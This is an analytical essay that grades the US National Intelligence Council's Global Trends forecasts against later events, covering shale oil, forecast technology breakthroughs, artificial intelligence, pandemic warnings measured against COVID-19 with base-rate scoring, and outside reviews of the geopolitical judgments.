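American companies learned to extract gas and then oil from shale by drilling sideways through the rock and fracturing it with water, sand and chemicals at high pressure. US crude production rose from 5 million barrels a day in 2008 to more than 13 million in 2024, the highest of any country. This increase was probably the most important change in energy supply during the period the first four editions covered.

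The council was at first optimistic about oil and gas supply, and its general reasoning has held up fairly well. In GT 2010 it wrote that technology could provide the extra oil the world would need by 2010, which it estimated at roughly OPEC's entire output at the time. The actual increase was about half as large. In GT 2015 it cited estimates that 80 percent of the world's available oil and 95 percent of its gas were still in the ground, and it singled out deep-water drilling as the technique that was opening new fields.

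By November 2008, four months after oil reached a record $147 a barrel, the National Intelligence Council had become much gloomier about energy supply. GT 2025 said that production outside OPEC would not keep pace with demand, that fewer countries would be able to expand output, and that Russia and Iran would emerge as "energy kingpins". It listed several ways oil prices might fall, including slower growth, better efficiency, and more production in Iraq, Angola and Central Asia, but it did not list more production in the United States. The council expected North America to supply 18 percent of the world's oil and gas by 2025, but by 2024 the region was supplying close to 30 percent of each.

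One of the council's figures was nevertheless almost exactly right. The council cited a projection that six countries (Saudi Arabia, Iran, Kuwait, the United Arab Emirates, Iraq and Russia) would produce 39 percent of the world's oil in 2025, and they produced roughly that share in 2024. But they had produced about 40 percent in 2008, so the projection was in effect a forecast of no change, although the council presented it as evidence that supply was becoming concentrated. A grader who checked only this figure would mark it correct and overlook the shale boom.

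The council had reason to expect shale gas to grow. Mitchell Energy had made shale fracturing profitable in Texas in the late 1990s, and shale already provided about a tenth of American gas in 2008. The council also cited a study which found that a new production technology in the energy sector takes 25 years on average to become widely adopted. Counting from Mitchell's success, that gives the early 2020s, within the period the report covered. The council explained that new fuels spread slowly because they need new infrastructure, but shale gas could use America's existing pipelines. The council applied this reasoning to hydrogen, biofuels and other replacements for oil and gas, but apparently not to new ways of producing oil and gas.

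GT 2030, published in December 2012, corrected the omission. The shale boom was obvious by then, and the council wrote that the United States might become energy independent in as little as 10 to 20 years. Seven years later, in 2019, the country exported more energy than it imported for the first time since the early 1950s. Even after noticing the technology, the council underestimated the speed of change, a fault it had found in its own earlier editions.

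### The breakthroughs expected by 2025

GT 2025 lists nine "technology breakthroughs" that might occur by 2025. Six came from *Disruptive Civil Technologies* (2008), a study that SRI Consulting Business Intelligence wrote for the National Intelligence Council seven months earlier. The other three are clean water and two kinds of human enhancement. The firm's analysts started with 102 candidates, grouped and described them, and picked the six they thought most likely to strengthen or weaken American power. They counted a technology as disruptive if it could cause even a temporary change in the country's geopolitical, military or economic strength or in its social cohesion.

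The council sorted the nine into "probable", "possible" and "plausible". It said these ratings referred to development and first deployment, since widespread use might take longer. The timing grades below use the same standard.

| Technology | Position by 2025 | Direction | Timing | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects on the internet | About 20 billion connected devices | Right | Right | Better stock control, but closed societies stayed closed |
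| Clean water | Cheaper desalination, widely used in Israel and the Gulf | Right | Right | Local benefits |
| Energy storage | Battery packs about 90 percent cheaper than in 2010 | Right | Right | Electric cars spread, but oil exporters survived |
| Treatments for ageing | No approved drug that slows ageing in people | Not yet | Late | None |
| Clean coal | A handful of power plants that capture carbon | Barely | Late | None |
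| Strength augmentation | Exoskeletons in clinics and some factories | Right | Right | Slight |
| Biofuels | Crop-based fuels common, fuel from algae still uneconomic | Partly right | Late | Slight |
| Service robots | Robot vacuum cleaners, warehouse robots, some driverless taxis | Right | Partly right | Little effect yet on unskilled work |
| Cognitive augmentation | Brain implants in small trials | Partly right | Late | None from implants |

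The council judged the direction of most of the nine technologies reasonably well, but only batteries and connected devices had effects close to the scale it described. It mostly wrote that the technologies "could" have such effects, and it listed barriers for each, often the right ones. For clean coal, it named the cost of capturing carbon and uncertainty about regulation, and both kept investors away.

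Readers sometimes dropped the council's hedges. Computerworld's *Agency sees robots replacing humans service jobs by 2025* reported in 2008 that, according to the council, robots would be advanced enough by 2025 to take over low-skilled jobs. The council had written that widespread use of robots "could" disrupt unskilled labour markets. The forecast failed as the magazine reported it, but the council's own wording is very hard to prove wrong.

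Two fair graders could mark GT 2025's energy forecast differently. GT 2025 said that "the most likely occurrence by 2025" was a technological breakthrough that would provide an alternative to oil and natural gas, but that its use would lag because of infrastructure costs. One grader could call this correct because solar panels and batteries became about 90 percent cheaper and electric vehicles made up more than a fifth of new cars sold in 2024, while the world still burned more oil than ever because replacing old equipment takes decades. That grader could add that the report had elsewhere identified solar, wind and better batteries as the best chance of a quick transition.

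The other grader could call the forecast wrong. Solar panels and lithium batteries both existed in 2008 and became cheap through years of gradual improvement in factories, which is not what most people mean by a breakthrough. Neither can yet replace oil in long-haul aircraft, and the most dramatic change in energy technology produced more oil and gas. This grader could also cite the council's statement that new energy technologies "probably will not be commercially viable and widespread by 2025", although wind and solar generated about 15 percent of the world's electricity in 2024. The graders disagree only about what "breakthrough" means, and the council could have prevented this in 2008 by naming a price, such as the cost at which an electric car would match a petrol one. The first grader's reading seems slightly better, because the council described the lag so accurately.

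Omissions are even harder to grade fairly, because no report can mention everything and anyone looking back will think first of the technologies that became famous. In a fair test, someone who had not read the report would list the important technologies of 2025, and a reviewer would then check whether the report mentioned each one. Comparing the report with later events also cannot show why something is missing. Someone at one of the council's workshops may have raised shale in 2008 and lost the argument, but nobody could tell from the published report.

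### Artificial intelligence

The council's early view of technology centered on four fields: information technology, biotechnology, materials and nanotechnology. *The Global Technology Revolution*, a RAND study that the council sponsored for GT 2015, covered biotechnology, materials and nanotechnology, and their implications for information technology. *Mapping the Global Future* (National Intelligence Council, 2004) had about three pages on "The Technology Revolution", mainly about the convergence of the four fields. *The Global Technology Revolution 2020, Executive Summary* (Silberglitt, 2006) covered the same four for the council again. Artificial intelligence was not one of these fields or one of the six global trends in GT 2010, and the technology chapter of GT 2015 does not mention it.

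Analysts at the NSA, the US signals-intelligence agency, did consider artificial intelligence separately. A leaked NSA document describes a study of the world in 2020 that examined six technologies, the first of which was artificial intelligence. Its title, "Waiting for HAL", refers to the computer in the film *2001* and suggests some doubt about whether artificial intelligence would ever arrive.

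Global Trends first discussed AI in connection with robots. In the 2008 box, the council wrote that advanced service robots might incorporate artificial intelligence, and it listed things holding robots back, "especially artificial intelligence." In the underlying study, which was more explicit, SRI's analysts thought truly intelligent robots were unlikely by 2025. They saw AI as the key barrier and expected most of the hardware (sensors, motors and power systems) to be ready by then. They wrote that robotics was unlikely to transform geopolitics without a "massive advance" in AI.

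The conclusion about robots held up, but the reason for it looks largely wrong. By 2025 AI programs could hold a conversation, write working software and pass professional examinations, while nobody sold a robot that could reliably tidy an ordinary kitchen. The analysts were not completely wrong, because controlling a robot's hand is partly an AI problem. But they treated AI as something a robot would need, so they never asked what it might do on an ordinary computer or phone.

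Their four robotics scenarios show the same limitation. The scenarios differ in how far the technology advances, with AI as the main difference between the outcomes, and in whether governments and companies keep paying for it. In the most optimistic scenario, "Autonomous World", driverless cars are commonplace, robots replace skilled factory workers, and unemployment rises. "Lost Patience" is probably the closest to what happened. In it, AI makes major advances before 2025 but too late to save enthusiasm for robots, so companies put the advances into other products, especially vehicles and consumer electronics. Even this scenario understates the change, since investors put large sums into AI instead of losing patience.

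A single detail can mislead someone grading these scenarios. In a third one, "Niche Products", Chinese competition forces the American company iRobot to sell its household-robot business in 2015. The real iRobot, maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner, filed for bankruptcy in December 2025 and agreed to a takeover by its Chinese manufacturer. Quoted alone, that detail could make the analysts look prescient, though ten years early. But the same scenario also assumes that AI research stalls and "becomes nebulous", which was badly wrong.

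The study's one good warning was that terrorists might start to use unmanned systems by 2025 because simple commercial machines would be widely available. The Islamic State group was dropping grenades from shop-bought drones in Iraq in 2016 and 2017. The attacks needed hardly any AI, and the warning came true because the drones were cheap.

The analysts thought the market for robots outside industry could reach $15 billion by 2015. The International Federation of Robotics put sales that year at about $7 billion. The analysts expected robots to hurt lower-income service workers in particular, and the council likewise wrote about unskilled labour and migration. The first jobs in which AI took over a large share of the work were in programming, translation and customer support, which are mostly done at a computer. The council correctly expected machines to disrupt the labour market but misjudged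 which workers they would affect. This error about social effects followed from the earlier decision to consider AI only as a part of robots.

The council deserves little blame for not foreseeing in 2008 how fast AI would advance, since few specialists expected it either. The method behind the recent progress, training very large neural networks on huge amounts of data, was a minority interest until 2012, when a network called AlexNet beat its rivals by a wide margin in a contest to recognize objects in photographs. The council's choice of categories is easier to criticize, because a shortlist of technologies organized by product, such as robots, biofuels and batteries, leaves little room for a general method that could improve many products at once.

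GT 2030 appeared about ten weeks after AlexNet's victory, but it still had no separate heading for AI. It did have a section on disruptive technologies, and Defense Media Network thought it put far more weight on technology than the previous four editions. According to the foreword, reprinted in SpaceRef's *Alternative Worlds* (2012), the people the council consulted about these technologies included scientists at the Sandia and Oak Ridge laboratories and entrepreneurs in Silicon Valley. The council organized the section around information technology, automation and manufacturing, resources, and health, and discussed robots and driverless vehicles under automation.

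The council added AI to its short list of global trends in January 2017, warning that AI and automation threatened to change industries faster than economies could adjust, displacing workers and closing off the usual route by which poor countries develop. This forecast was better than the 2008 one because it no longer depended on robots. The prediction about speed has held up well. At the end of 2026, the evidence on displacement is still mixed, and it is too early to say much about poor countries.

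GT 2040, published in March 2021, was the first edition to treat AI at length as its own subject. The council defined AI and distinguished programs built for a particular task from artificial general intelligence, a possible future system that would match or exceed human understanding and learning. It expected AI to affect almost every part of life by 2040, with better health care, safer transport, personalized education, higher crop yields and improved software for everyday tasks. The council added in the introduction that countries able to exploit AI might use the extra productivity to provide more services, reduce their debts and pay for ageing populations. It expected the benefits to be uneven within and between countries.

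The direction of GT 2040's AI forecasts looks right, but their pace already looks too slow. OpenAI released ChatGPT twenty months after the report, and personalized tutoring programs built on such models followed within a few months. By December 2026, more than a billion people were using AI. It was writing most of the code at the leading AI companies and had solved famous open problems in mathematics. The council's horizon was 2040, so nothing it wrote is strictly wrong yet. But a reader who relied on the report would have expected to have about twenty years to adapt to changes that took less than six in some fields.

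The economic consequences are less clear. The forecast of uneven benefits is holding so far, since American and Chinese companies make nearly all of the most capable models. There is no sign yet that any government has used AI to reduce its debt. The council may have been too hopeful about debt reduction, or it may take until the 2030s.

GT 2040 underestimated AI but overestimated the spread of connected devices. It cited a projection that the number of devices would grow from about 10 billion in 2018 to 64 billion by 2025, but market researchers counted only about 20 billion. Assuming that technology always moves faster than expected would therefore have improved the report's AI forecast but made its device forecast worse.

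GT 2040 goes well beyond the earlier editions on the dangers of AI. The council warned that synthetic media could distort people's sense of what is true and destabilize societies. Convincing fakes soon became cheap to make. In January 2024, thousands of New Hampshire voters received a phone call in which an imitation of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the state's primary. It is much more doubtful that such fakes have destabilized any society. The council also included "runaway AI" in a short box on existential risks, alongside engineered pandemics, nanotechnology weapons and nuclear war. It did not estimate the probability of any of these risks or name events that should make a reader more worried.

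## The pandemic warnings and COVID-19

The council warned about new infectious diseases in all five editions it published from 2000 to 2017, and in GT 2025 it got several features of COVID-19 right. But it never gave a probability for a pandemic, and specialists had been issuing similar warnings for years. The passages summarized expert opinion at the time well, including some of its mistakes. Nobody can show that the warnings were better forecasts than a short calculation from the dates of past pandemics.

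### What the council wrote

GT 2015 listed "another global epidemic on the scale of HIV/AIDS" in its box of eight discontinuities, on the same line as sudden climate change. It said that either might do grave damage to several rich countries and so produce a lasting global consensus on health and the environment. The main text predicted that governments would have less and less control over diseases crossing their borders. But it also predicted that countries would cooperate effectively on developing vaccines and watching for outbreaks, and the chapter on the economy treated infectious disease as something that held back poor countries.

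Eugene Carroll, a retired American admiral, wrote in a commentary in the Wilson Center's *The U.S. National Intelligence Council's Global Trends 2015* that the council's report lacked any recognition of "pandemics such as AIDS". That was wrong, since the council forecast that South Africa's population would fall because of AIDS. He had a better case when he argued that pandemics threatened everyone and that it was a mistake to think of them as pockets of disease in poor countries.

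The council wrote about pandemics again in GT 2020, published in December 2004, the year after an outbreak of SARS, a coronavirus disease, had killed nearly 800 people. Code and Dagger's *When US Intel Predicted a Future 2020, 'Pandemic' Got Short Rift* quotes the passage. The council reported that some experts thought a new pandemic was "only a matter of time", and compared it to the influenza of 1918–19. It expected such a disease to be devastating in the megacities of Africa, China and South Asia. It said globalization would be in danger if deaths "rose into the millions in several major countries" and travel and trade stopped for a long time. But the council was reassured that health authorities had contained SARS.

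Journalists later described this passage very differently. Bloomberg presented it as a prediction that if anything derailed economic integration, it would probably be a new disease. The council had written only that a pandemic "could stop globalization". Code and Dagger pointed out that pandemics took up one short section of the report.

GT 2025, published in November 2008, has the most detailed warning, a one-page box on a new respiratory illness that spreads easily and makes people severely ill. The council considered bird flu strains such as H5N1 likely candidates, but it also named the SARS coronavirus. It thought the disease would probably appear first where people lived close together and close to livestock, as in many parts of China and Southeast Asia. Poor monitoring there would delay its identification, perhaps for weeks, while travellers with mild symptoms or none carried it to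 other continents. New waves would follow every few months, with no effective vaccine. In the worst case, about a third of the world's population would fall ill and hundreds of millions would die, including tens of millions of Americans.

While preparing GT 2030, the council held a workshop called "Pandemics and the End of Globalization" with the Atlantic Council, a Washington research institute. One question was how likely a major outbreak was in the next two decades. GT 2030, published in December 2012, gives no figure for this. It lists a severe pandemic among eight "black swans", meaning unlikely events with very large effects. The council wrote that nobody could predict which pathogen would spread next, or when or where. But it thought that an easily transmitted respiratory disease that killed or incapacitated more than 1 percent of its victims could leave millions of people suffering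 and dying around the world in less than six months.

In the January 2017 edition's "Islands" scenario, a fictional economist looks back on years in which countries turned inward, and mentions a "global pandemic of 2023" that sharply reduced travel, slowed trade and lowered productivity. Other foresight groups were writing similar stories. *Pandemonium* (2017), which the Berlin research institute GPPi published five months later, includes two hypothetical pandemics.

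### How the warnings compare with COVID-19

| | GT 2015 | GT 2020 | GT 2025 | GT 2030 | 2017 scenario | COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pathogen | Not named | Similar to 1918 influenza | Bird flu most likely, SARS coronavirus possible | New respiratory pathogen | Not named | Coronavirus related to SARS |
| Origin | Not given | Not given | Probably an area like parts of China or Southeast Asia | Unpredictable | Not given | Wuhan, China |
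| Travel | Governments lose control over spread | Rapid spread, possible halt to travel | Travellers without symptoms spread it | Worldwide within six months | Sharp fall in travel | Travellers without symptoms spread it, then travel collapsed |
| Deaths | On the scale of HIV/AIDS | Possibly millions in several countries | Hundreds of millions at worst | Millions | Not given | About 15 million by the end of 2021 |
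| Economy | Enormous costs | Globalization in danger | Losses worldwide | No figure | Slower trade, lower productivity | Output fell about 3 percent in 2020 |
| Politics | Lasting consensus on health | Overwhelmed health services | Tension over movement of people | Not given | Countries turn inward | Closed borders, polarization |
| Vaccines | Effective cooperation | Biotechnology will help | None effective at first | Not given | Not given | First fully tested one after about a year |

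GT 2025 was right about where the pandemic would start. It probably began in Wuhan, which CSIS's *Covid-19 Reshapes the Future* describes as a megacity of 11 million people. But southern China was the obvious guess in 2008, because SARS had started there and the influenza pandemics of 1957 and 1968 had probably started in or near it. The council also expected the disease to come from animals. Scientists and intelligence agencies still disagree about whether the virus came from animals or escaped from a laboratory, so we can't yet judge that part of the forecast.

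The council was also right that weeks would pass before anyone understood the danger, but it partly misjudged the reason. It attributed the delay to weak monitoring, when officials caused much of it. Wuhan doctors noticed unusual cases of pneumonia in late December 2019, and Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence on 11 January. But police reprimanded a doctor who had warned colleagues, and the government did not confirm until 20 January that the disease was spreading between people.

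The optimism in GT 2020 proved wrong because COVID-19 spread differently from SARS. People with SARS were most infectious once they were clearly ill, so hospitals could find and isolate them, but people with COVID-19 often passed it on before they had symptoms, or without ever having any. The council had allowed for this by 2008, when it wrote about travellers who did not know they were infected. It had expected the worst effects in cities with poor health care, but New York was among the first cities to suffer heavily.

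The biggest numerical error is in the death toll. The World Health Organization (WHO) estimates that about 15 million more people died in 2020 and 2021 than in normal years. Estimates that run into 2023 are higher, some above 25 million. "Hundreds of millions" means at least 200 million, which is at least seven times too many.

The council was roughly right about how many people would catch the disease, since probably more than a third of the world's population caught COVID-19 in the first two years, but it overestimated how deadly the disease would be. A third of the population in 2008 was about 2.2 billion people, so 200 million deaths would mean that the disease killed 9 percent of those who fell ill. COVID-19 killed well under 1 percent of the people it infected. H5N1 bird flu had killed about 60 percent of its known patients by 2008, so the council may have pictured a virus that spread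 like ordinary influenza and kept some of H5N1's deadliness. The council called this a worst case and added in a footnote that the figures were plausible values within a range.

GT 2030 comes closest on severity. By the end of June 2020, six months after the first reports from Wuhan, countries had confirmed 10 million cases and half a million deaths. That matches "millions of people suffering and dying" only if the millions include people who fell ill but survived.

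In GT 2025, the council overestimated the deaths but underestimated how much damage a less deadly disease could do. The 2008 box attributes the economic losses to a third of the world falling ill and does not mention closed schools or workplaces. In 2020, most of the loss came from people staying at home, on government orders or out of fear. World output fell by about 3 percent that year, whereas the International Monetary Fund had expected it to grow by 3.4 percent.

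Other experts made the same error. In September 2019, the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, a panel that the WHO and the World Bank set up, warned that a respiratory pandemic could kill 50 to 80 million people (The Week, *A world at risk*). The board estimated that a repeat of 1918 would cost up to 4.8 percent of a year's world output. COVID-19 killed a share of humanity roughly a tenth as large as the 1918 influenza did, yet world output in 2020 was more than 6 percent below what forecasters had expected.

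In GT 2040, published a year into the pandemic, the National Intelligence Council admitted that its earlier editions had "lacked a full picture of the breadth and depth of [a pandemic's] disruptive potential". Its account of COVID-19 includes many "unanticipated second- and third-order effects" that are missing from the 2008 box. For example, people divided along party lines over how to respond, and some governments used the disease as an excuse to suppress dissent. Women in particular left work to look after relatives, and money and staff moved away from fighting malaria, measles and polio.

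GT 2020's forecast about globalization is conditional, and it is hard to say whether the conditions were met. Estimates of excess deaths are several million in India, between one and two million in China, and a little over a million each in the United States and Russia. International tourist arrivals fell by more than 70 percent in 2020, but trade in goods fell by only about 5 percent and passed its 2019 level the next year. A critic could say that globalization survived the kind of pandemic the council feared, but a defender could reply that trade never stopped long enough to test the forecast.

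The council's political forecasts were less accurate. In GT 2025 it expected tension and conflict as governments tried to control the movement of people fleeing infection or looking for supplies. During COVID-19, governments did close their borders, but mostly to ordinary travellers, and their disputes were over masks and vaccines. The lasting consensus on health that the council had imagined in GT 2015 did not appear either. WHO members adopted a pandemic agreement in May 2025, after the United States had announced it was leaving the organization.

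Vaccines arrived faster than almost anyone expected. On 8 December 2020, less than eleven months after the Chinese scientists published the sequence, British hospitals began giving the first vaccine to have passed a full-scale trial. China and Russia had started vaccinating people before their own vaccines had finished testing. The council was right that people would face the first waves without a vaccine, but the only breakthrough it mentioned was against influenza. Cooperation worked better in research than in distribution. At the end of 2021, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose.

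### What past pandemics would have predicted

Someone who knew only the dates of earlier pandemics could also have warned of another one. Influenza pandemics began in 1918, 1957 and 1968, which makes three in the 90 years before GT 2025, or one every 30 years on average. If they arrive at random at a steady rate, the chance of at least one in a given period is 1 − exp(−t/T), where t is the length of the period, T is the average gap between pandemics, and exp(−t/T) is the chance that none occurs. For the 17 years from 2008 to 2025:

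Any influenza pandemic: 1 − exp(−17/30) ≈ 43%

One as severe as 1918: 1 − exp(−17/90) ≈ 17%

The first figure does not depend much on the choice of period. Starting with the pandemic of 1889 gives four pandemics in 119 years and again about 43 percent. Starting just after the 1918 pandemic leaves two pandemics in about 89 years and lowers the figure to 32 percent. The second figure is much less certain because it rests on a single event. One severe pandemic in 90 years is statistically compatible with a 17-year risk anywhere from under 1 percent to about 65 percent.

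COVID-19 was the deadliest respiratory pandemic since 1918, according to a Global Preparedness Monitoring Board report covered in The National's *WHO warns world is not keeping up with risk of worse pandemic* (2026), though it was not influenza and was much less deadly than the 1918 pandemic. Of the three pandemics before 2008, only the one in 1918 killed at least as large a share of humanity as COVID-19 did, so the 17 percent figure is also the better baseline for a pandemic at least as bad as COVID-19.

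A scorer also has to decide which pandemic to compare with GT 2025's warning. Swine flu, a new influenza virus, appeared in Mexico and the United States in April 2009, five months after publication, and the WHO declared a pandemic that June. If the warning was that some pandemic would happen by 2025, it came true almost at once. But the council had described a virulent disease, and swine flu was mild. Future Agenda's *Global Pandemics* called it "in some ways a false alarm". COVID-19 fits the description much better, though it did not approach the worst case. The council could have avoided this ambiguity by specifying a criterion such as "a new respiratory disease that kills at least five million people in two years".

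The warning gave no probability, so we can't tell whether it beat the 43 percent baseline. The title of the box in GT 2025 refers to the "potential emergence" of a pandemic, which a reader might reasonably take to mean 20 percent or 60 percent. Because a pandemic did happen, the baseline has a Brier score of (0.43 − 1)², or about 0.32, where lower is better. A forecast of 20 percent would score 0.64, twice the baseline's score, and one of 60 percent would score 0.16, half of it.

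Even if the forecast had given a pandemic a 60 percent chance, COVID-19 would have been only weak evidence of forecasting skill. A pandemic is only 1.4 times as likely at a true chance of 60 percent as at the base rate of 43 percent, so a single one can hardly distinguish a skilled forecaster from one who copied the base rate. Telling them apart would take many forecasts on different subjects.

The undated warnings are even harder to score. Anyone who warns every few years that a pandemic is possible will eventually be right, and the five editions repeat much the same warning, so they should not count as five successes. The "2023" in the 2017 scenario is part of a story, so the report should not get credit for being only three years off.

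Long lists of possible shocks have a similar advantage. Suppose each of the eight black swans in GT 2030 had an independent 10 percent chance of happening by 2030. The chance of at least one happening would be 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57 percent, so the council could probably have pointed to a success whichever risks it had chosen. GT 2015 also listed eight possible shocks, including an epidemic on the scale of HIV/AIDS, which did not happen by 2015. AIDS had killed about 20 million people by the end of 2000, so COVID-19 was arguably an epidemic of that size, but it came five years too late.

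### Whether the council was prescient

Paul Pillar, a National Intelligence Officer from 2000 to 2005, credited the series in The National Interest's *How Tulsi Gabbard Is Censoring the Future*, writing that earlier editions had "presciently identified possibilities like global pandemics". The best evidence for this view is the 2008 box, in which the council named the right family of virus as a candidate, gave the right region, and understood that people without symptoms could carry the disease abroad. The council also kept returning to pandemics in reports meant for new presidents, when most foreign policy questions concerned wars and terrorism.

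But specialists already knew nearly all of this. In 2007 virologists in Hong Kong warned that the SARS-like viruses in horseshoe bats, together with the habit of eating wild mammals in southern China, were a time bomb. Their warning was more exact than the one the council published a year later. In a book published the same year as GT 2025, the scientist Vaclav Smil concluded that another viral pandemic in the near future was certain and that the world would be unprepared, as he recalls in The MIT Press Reader's *A Complete History of Pandemics*. Michael Osterholm, an infectious-disease researcher at the University of Minnesota, told an interviewer in Contagion's *The Spanish Flu Pandemic 100 Years Later* that the next deadly pandemic was "just a matter of when and where it starts". In 2004 the council had itself attributed almost the same opinion to "some experts".

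The specialists' mistakes were similar too. The Globe Post (2018) reported that scientists thought bird flu was the most likely source of the next influenza pandemic, which they expected to kill up to 150 million people. Their warnings are not much easier to score than the council's, since Osterholm gave no date and "the near future" has no clear end. So the council did no worse than the experts it consulted, but there is little sign that it foresaw more. Calling its forecast "prescient" seems too generous to me, since any epidemiologist could have supplied the main elements.

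Passing on what specialists know is still useful, because a president's advisers do not read virology journals. The 2008 box could have helped a health official prepare even though it gave no probability. If travellers without symptoms can spread a disease, fever checks at airports will miss many of them. If waves return every few months, hospitals need supplies and staff for more than one. If no vaccine exists at first, masks and tests matter a great deal. The United States, however, had used up much of its stock of masks in 2009 and never fully replaced it.

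Detail can also mislead. An official who prepared mainly for H5N1 would have bought influenza drugs and vaccines, which do nothing against a coronavirus. The advice that held up best applied to any respiratory disease.

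## What outside reviewers concluded about the geopolitical judgments

Most of Global Trends is about governments and wars. Few official statistics exist to check the council's judgments on those subjects, so the main evidence is a handful of outside reviews. They mostly found that the council foresaw gradual changes, especially China's rise, but missed or misjudged sudden ones, such as the attacks of September 2001, the 2008 financial crisis and Russia's seizure of Crimea. This is probably broadly right, but the reviews are weaker evidence than the population figures. Most are short pieces of journalism, the reviewers picked whichever statements interested them, and two blamed the council for things it had not written.

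### GT 2010

The council released GT 2030 in December 2012, and within two weeks two reviewers had gone back to check the first edition's forecasts.

The harsher review came from NightWatch, an intelligence newsletter, whose reviewer wrote in Townhall's *A Look at Government Predictions from 1997* that it was hard to imagine a trends assessment as wrong as GT 2010. The reviewer argued that almost every judgment in it depended on continued growth in the world economy, an assumption the council never stated or examined. The reviewer claimed that when the economy shrank after 2008, every forecast that relied on growth failed.

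The first part of this criticism is fair. In the text on ODNI's website, the council projected that real income per person would grow more than 2 percent a year until 2010. It warned that some countries would lose out, but not that growth might stop. The second part is wrong, even about growth. World output fell in 2009 and recovered the next year. From 1997 to 2010, income per person grew a little under 2 percent a year at market exchange rates and about 2.5 percent weighted by purchasing power. The council's projection was therefore close despite the crisis.

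The reviewer also objected that the council had insisted the United States was in decline, but the council had written nearly the opposite, that no other power would match American battlefield technology by 2010. The reviewer may have been thinking of its forecast that governments in general would lose control over trade, money and information. The reviewer's complaint about vague language is more justified, since the council wrote repeatedly about countries' "agendas" without explaining what it meant.

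The Washington Times (2012) listed four failures of GT 2010 and no successes. The council had not foreseen the 2008 crisis or the crises that began in Asia in 1997 and spread to Russia and Brazil. It had written that the erosion of Moscow's authority would "not be easily reversed", shortly before Vladimir Putin reversed much of it. It had also predicted that North Korea would be transformed within 15 years, ending military tension on the peninsula.

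Other experts shared the council's mistaken view of North Korea, which was then in the middle of a famine. In 1997, a CIA panel of former policymakers, intelligence officers and outside experts met to discuss the country's future, and most of them doubted that it could continue as it was for more than five years, according to declassified documents published by the National Security Archive (2006). Consulting more experts would probably not have corrected the forecast, because so many of them agreed with it. The council was slow to drop the idea. In GT 2015, it still reported observers' view that unification would consume South Korea's energies for 10 to 15 years, although it now treated unification as uncertain and described what to expect without it.

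Two lists of failures can't show how often the council was right. A fairer sample would follow a rule, such as including every unconditional forecast in the regional chapters that a ruler, party or regime would lose power by 2010, or that a new state would appear. GT 2010 contains seven such forecasts.

| Forecast in GT 2010 | What happened by 2010 | Was "no change" closer? |
|---|---|---|
| North Korea transformed | Same ruling family, two nuclear tests | Yes |
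| Leadership successions in Southeast Asia, hardest in Indonesia | Suharto fell in May 1998 after riots | No |
| Saddam Husayn gone from Iraq | The United States and its allies overthrew him in 2003 | No |
| A second generation of leaders in Iran | A younger president, but the same supreme leader | Unclear |
| A Palestinian state, in practice if not in law | Limited self-rule, split between two governments | Yes |
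| Smooth succession to Mandela in South Africa | Mandela retired in 1999 | No |
| Mexico's ruling party loses its dominance | It lost the presidency in 2000 after 71 years | No |

The council beat a forecast of "no change" on four of the seven, though two of those were easy because Suharto was 76 when the public edition appeared and Mandela had already said he would serve only one term. The record is mediocre, not the disaster NightWatch described. The forecast about Saddam is also an odd success, because the report's readers brought about the outcome it predicted.

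### GT 2015

Two reviews of GT 2015 reached different verdicts on terrorism from much the same material. Pavgi's December 2014 article for the news site Defense One, *What the Intelligence Community Thought Would Happen in 2015*, covered seven subjects: China, Russia, terrorism, Iraq, Iran, North Korea and cyber attacks. For each, he quoted a passage and set recent news beside it. He answered "sort of" to the question of whether anyone can predict chaos.

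Pavgi relied heavily on David Gordon, one of the report's main authors, who told him that the fundamental thing they got right was China's importance. Some of the other evidence is thin. For example, Pavgi cited two Chinese ships docking in Iran as support for the forecast that China would expand its influence without regard to American interests. The clearest miss in his review concerns Iraq, which the council thought could build a nuclear weapon by 2015. Inspectors found no active weapons programme after the 2003 invasion. But because the council had written "could", a defender might still argue that the forecast wasn't wrong.

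*Retour sur le document de prospective américain Global Trends 2015* (François and Leprince, 2017) is a one-page note by two interns at CESA, a French air force research centre. François and Leprince thought the council had judged states more accurately than threats that cross borders. In their view, it broadly understood where China and Russia were going, although it underestimated the recovery of Russia's conventional forces. They thought it had badly underestimated terrorism and wrote that it had not mentioned al-Qaeda.

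Both reviews credit the council with expecting terrorists to exploit the internet and to settle in badly governed countries. Pavgi saw this as foresight. François and Leprince gave more weight to the scale of what followed, including the American "war on terror" and the spread of jihadist groups in Africa. They also argued that the political mood around George W. Bush's election encouraged people to talk about weapons of mass destruction and play down jihadism. The council's text partly supports them, because it discusses missiles and weapons of mass destruction at far greater length than terrorism.

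Their general rule about states is less convincing. In GT 2015 the council also thought Pakistan's central government would probably lose control of everything outside the Punjab and Karachi, which did not happen. It expected Afghanistan to remain internationally isolated, but from the end of 2001 the United States and its allies supported the Afghan government. It correctly expected the European Union to admit at least ten new members (thirteen had joined by 2015). The council misjudged states often enough that the contrast with terrorism may come mostly from the importance of one attack.

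### GT 2020

Defense One's *What US Intelligence Thought 2020 Would Look Like*, from January 2020, is the only one of these reviews with a grading scheme. It lists six subjects as "right", three as "partially right" and four as "wrong". With half a point for each partial success, the council scores 7.5 out of 13, or 58 percent.

That figure depends on how the reviewer divided the subjects. Three of the six successes are fraying alliances, an "America First" movement and the wish to make America great again. All three describe the politics of Donald Trump's presidency, and the last is a generous reading of a forecast that the United States would lose power relative to its rivals. Counting them as one success leaves 5.5 out of 11, or half.

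At least three of the grades are for scenarios, which the council did not offer as predictions. The council got credit for "America First" because a fictional UN secretary-general mentions such groups in her diary. It lost a point because a different scenario described a military confrontation between China and Taiwan that never took place. A strict grader would leave out both.

The council expected populist leaders to exploit anger about globalization, but mainly in Latin America and Asia, not in the United States or Britain. It also foresaw a crisis over North Korea's weapons, with missiles able to reach the United States "well before 2020". North Korea first tested such a missile in July 2017, so the reviewer's grade was a little lenient about "well before" but right about the rest. This forecast was much better than the one it replaced, which was that North Korea would be transformed.

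### GT 2025

*Assessing Futures Intelligence* (Political Science Quarterly, 2022), by James Wirtz, a professor at the Naval Postgraduate School, and Roger George, a former CIA analyst, is the main academic review of any edition. It assesses the forecasts in GT 2025 and examines why some were accurate, why others failed and why the council overlooked some developments altogether. According to the journal's summary, Wirtz and George thought that scholars and intelligence officers had spent too little time on such questions. They identified several analytical biases and one critical factor that American studies of the future do not consider adequately, but the summary does not specify them.

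George had served as a National Intelligence Officer, so this was not entirely an outsider's view. Their article also appeared in 2022, three years before the 2025 horizon, so the two could not yet reach a final judgment on some forecasts.

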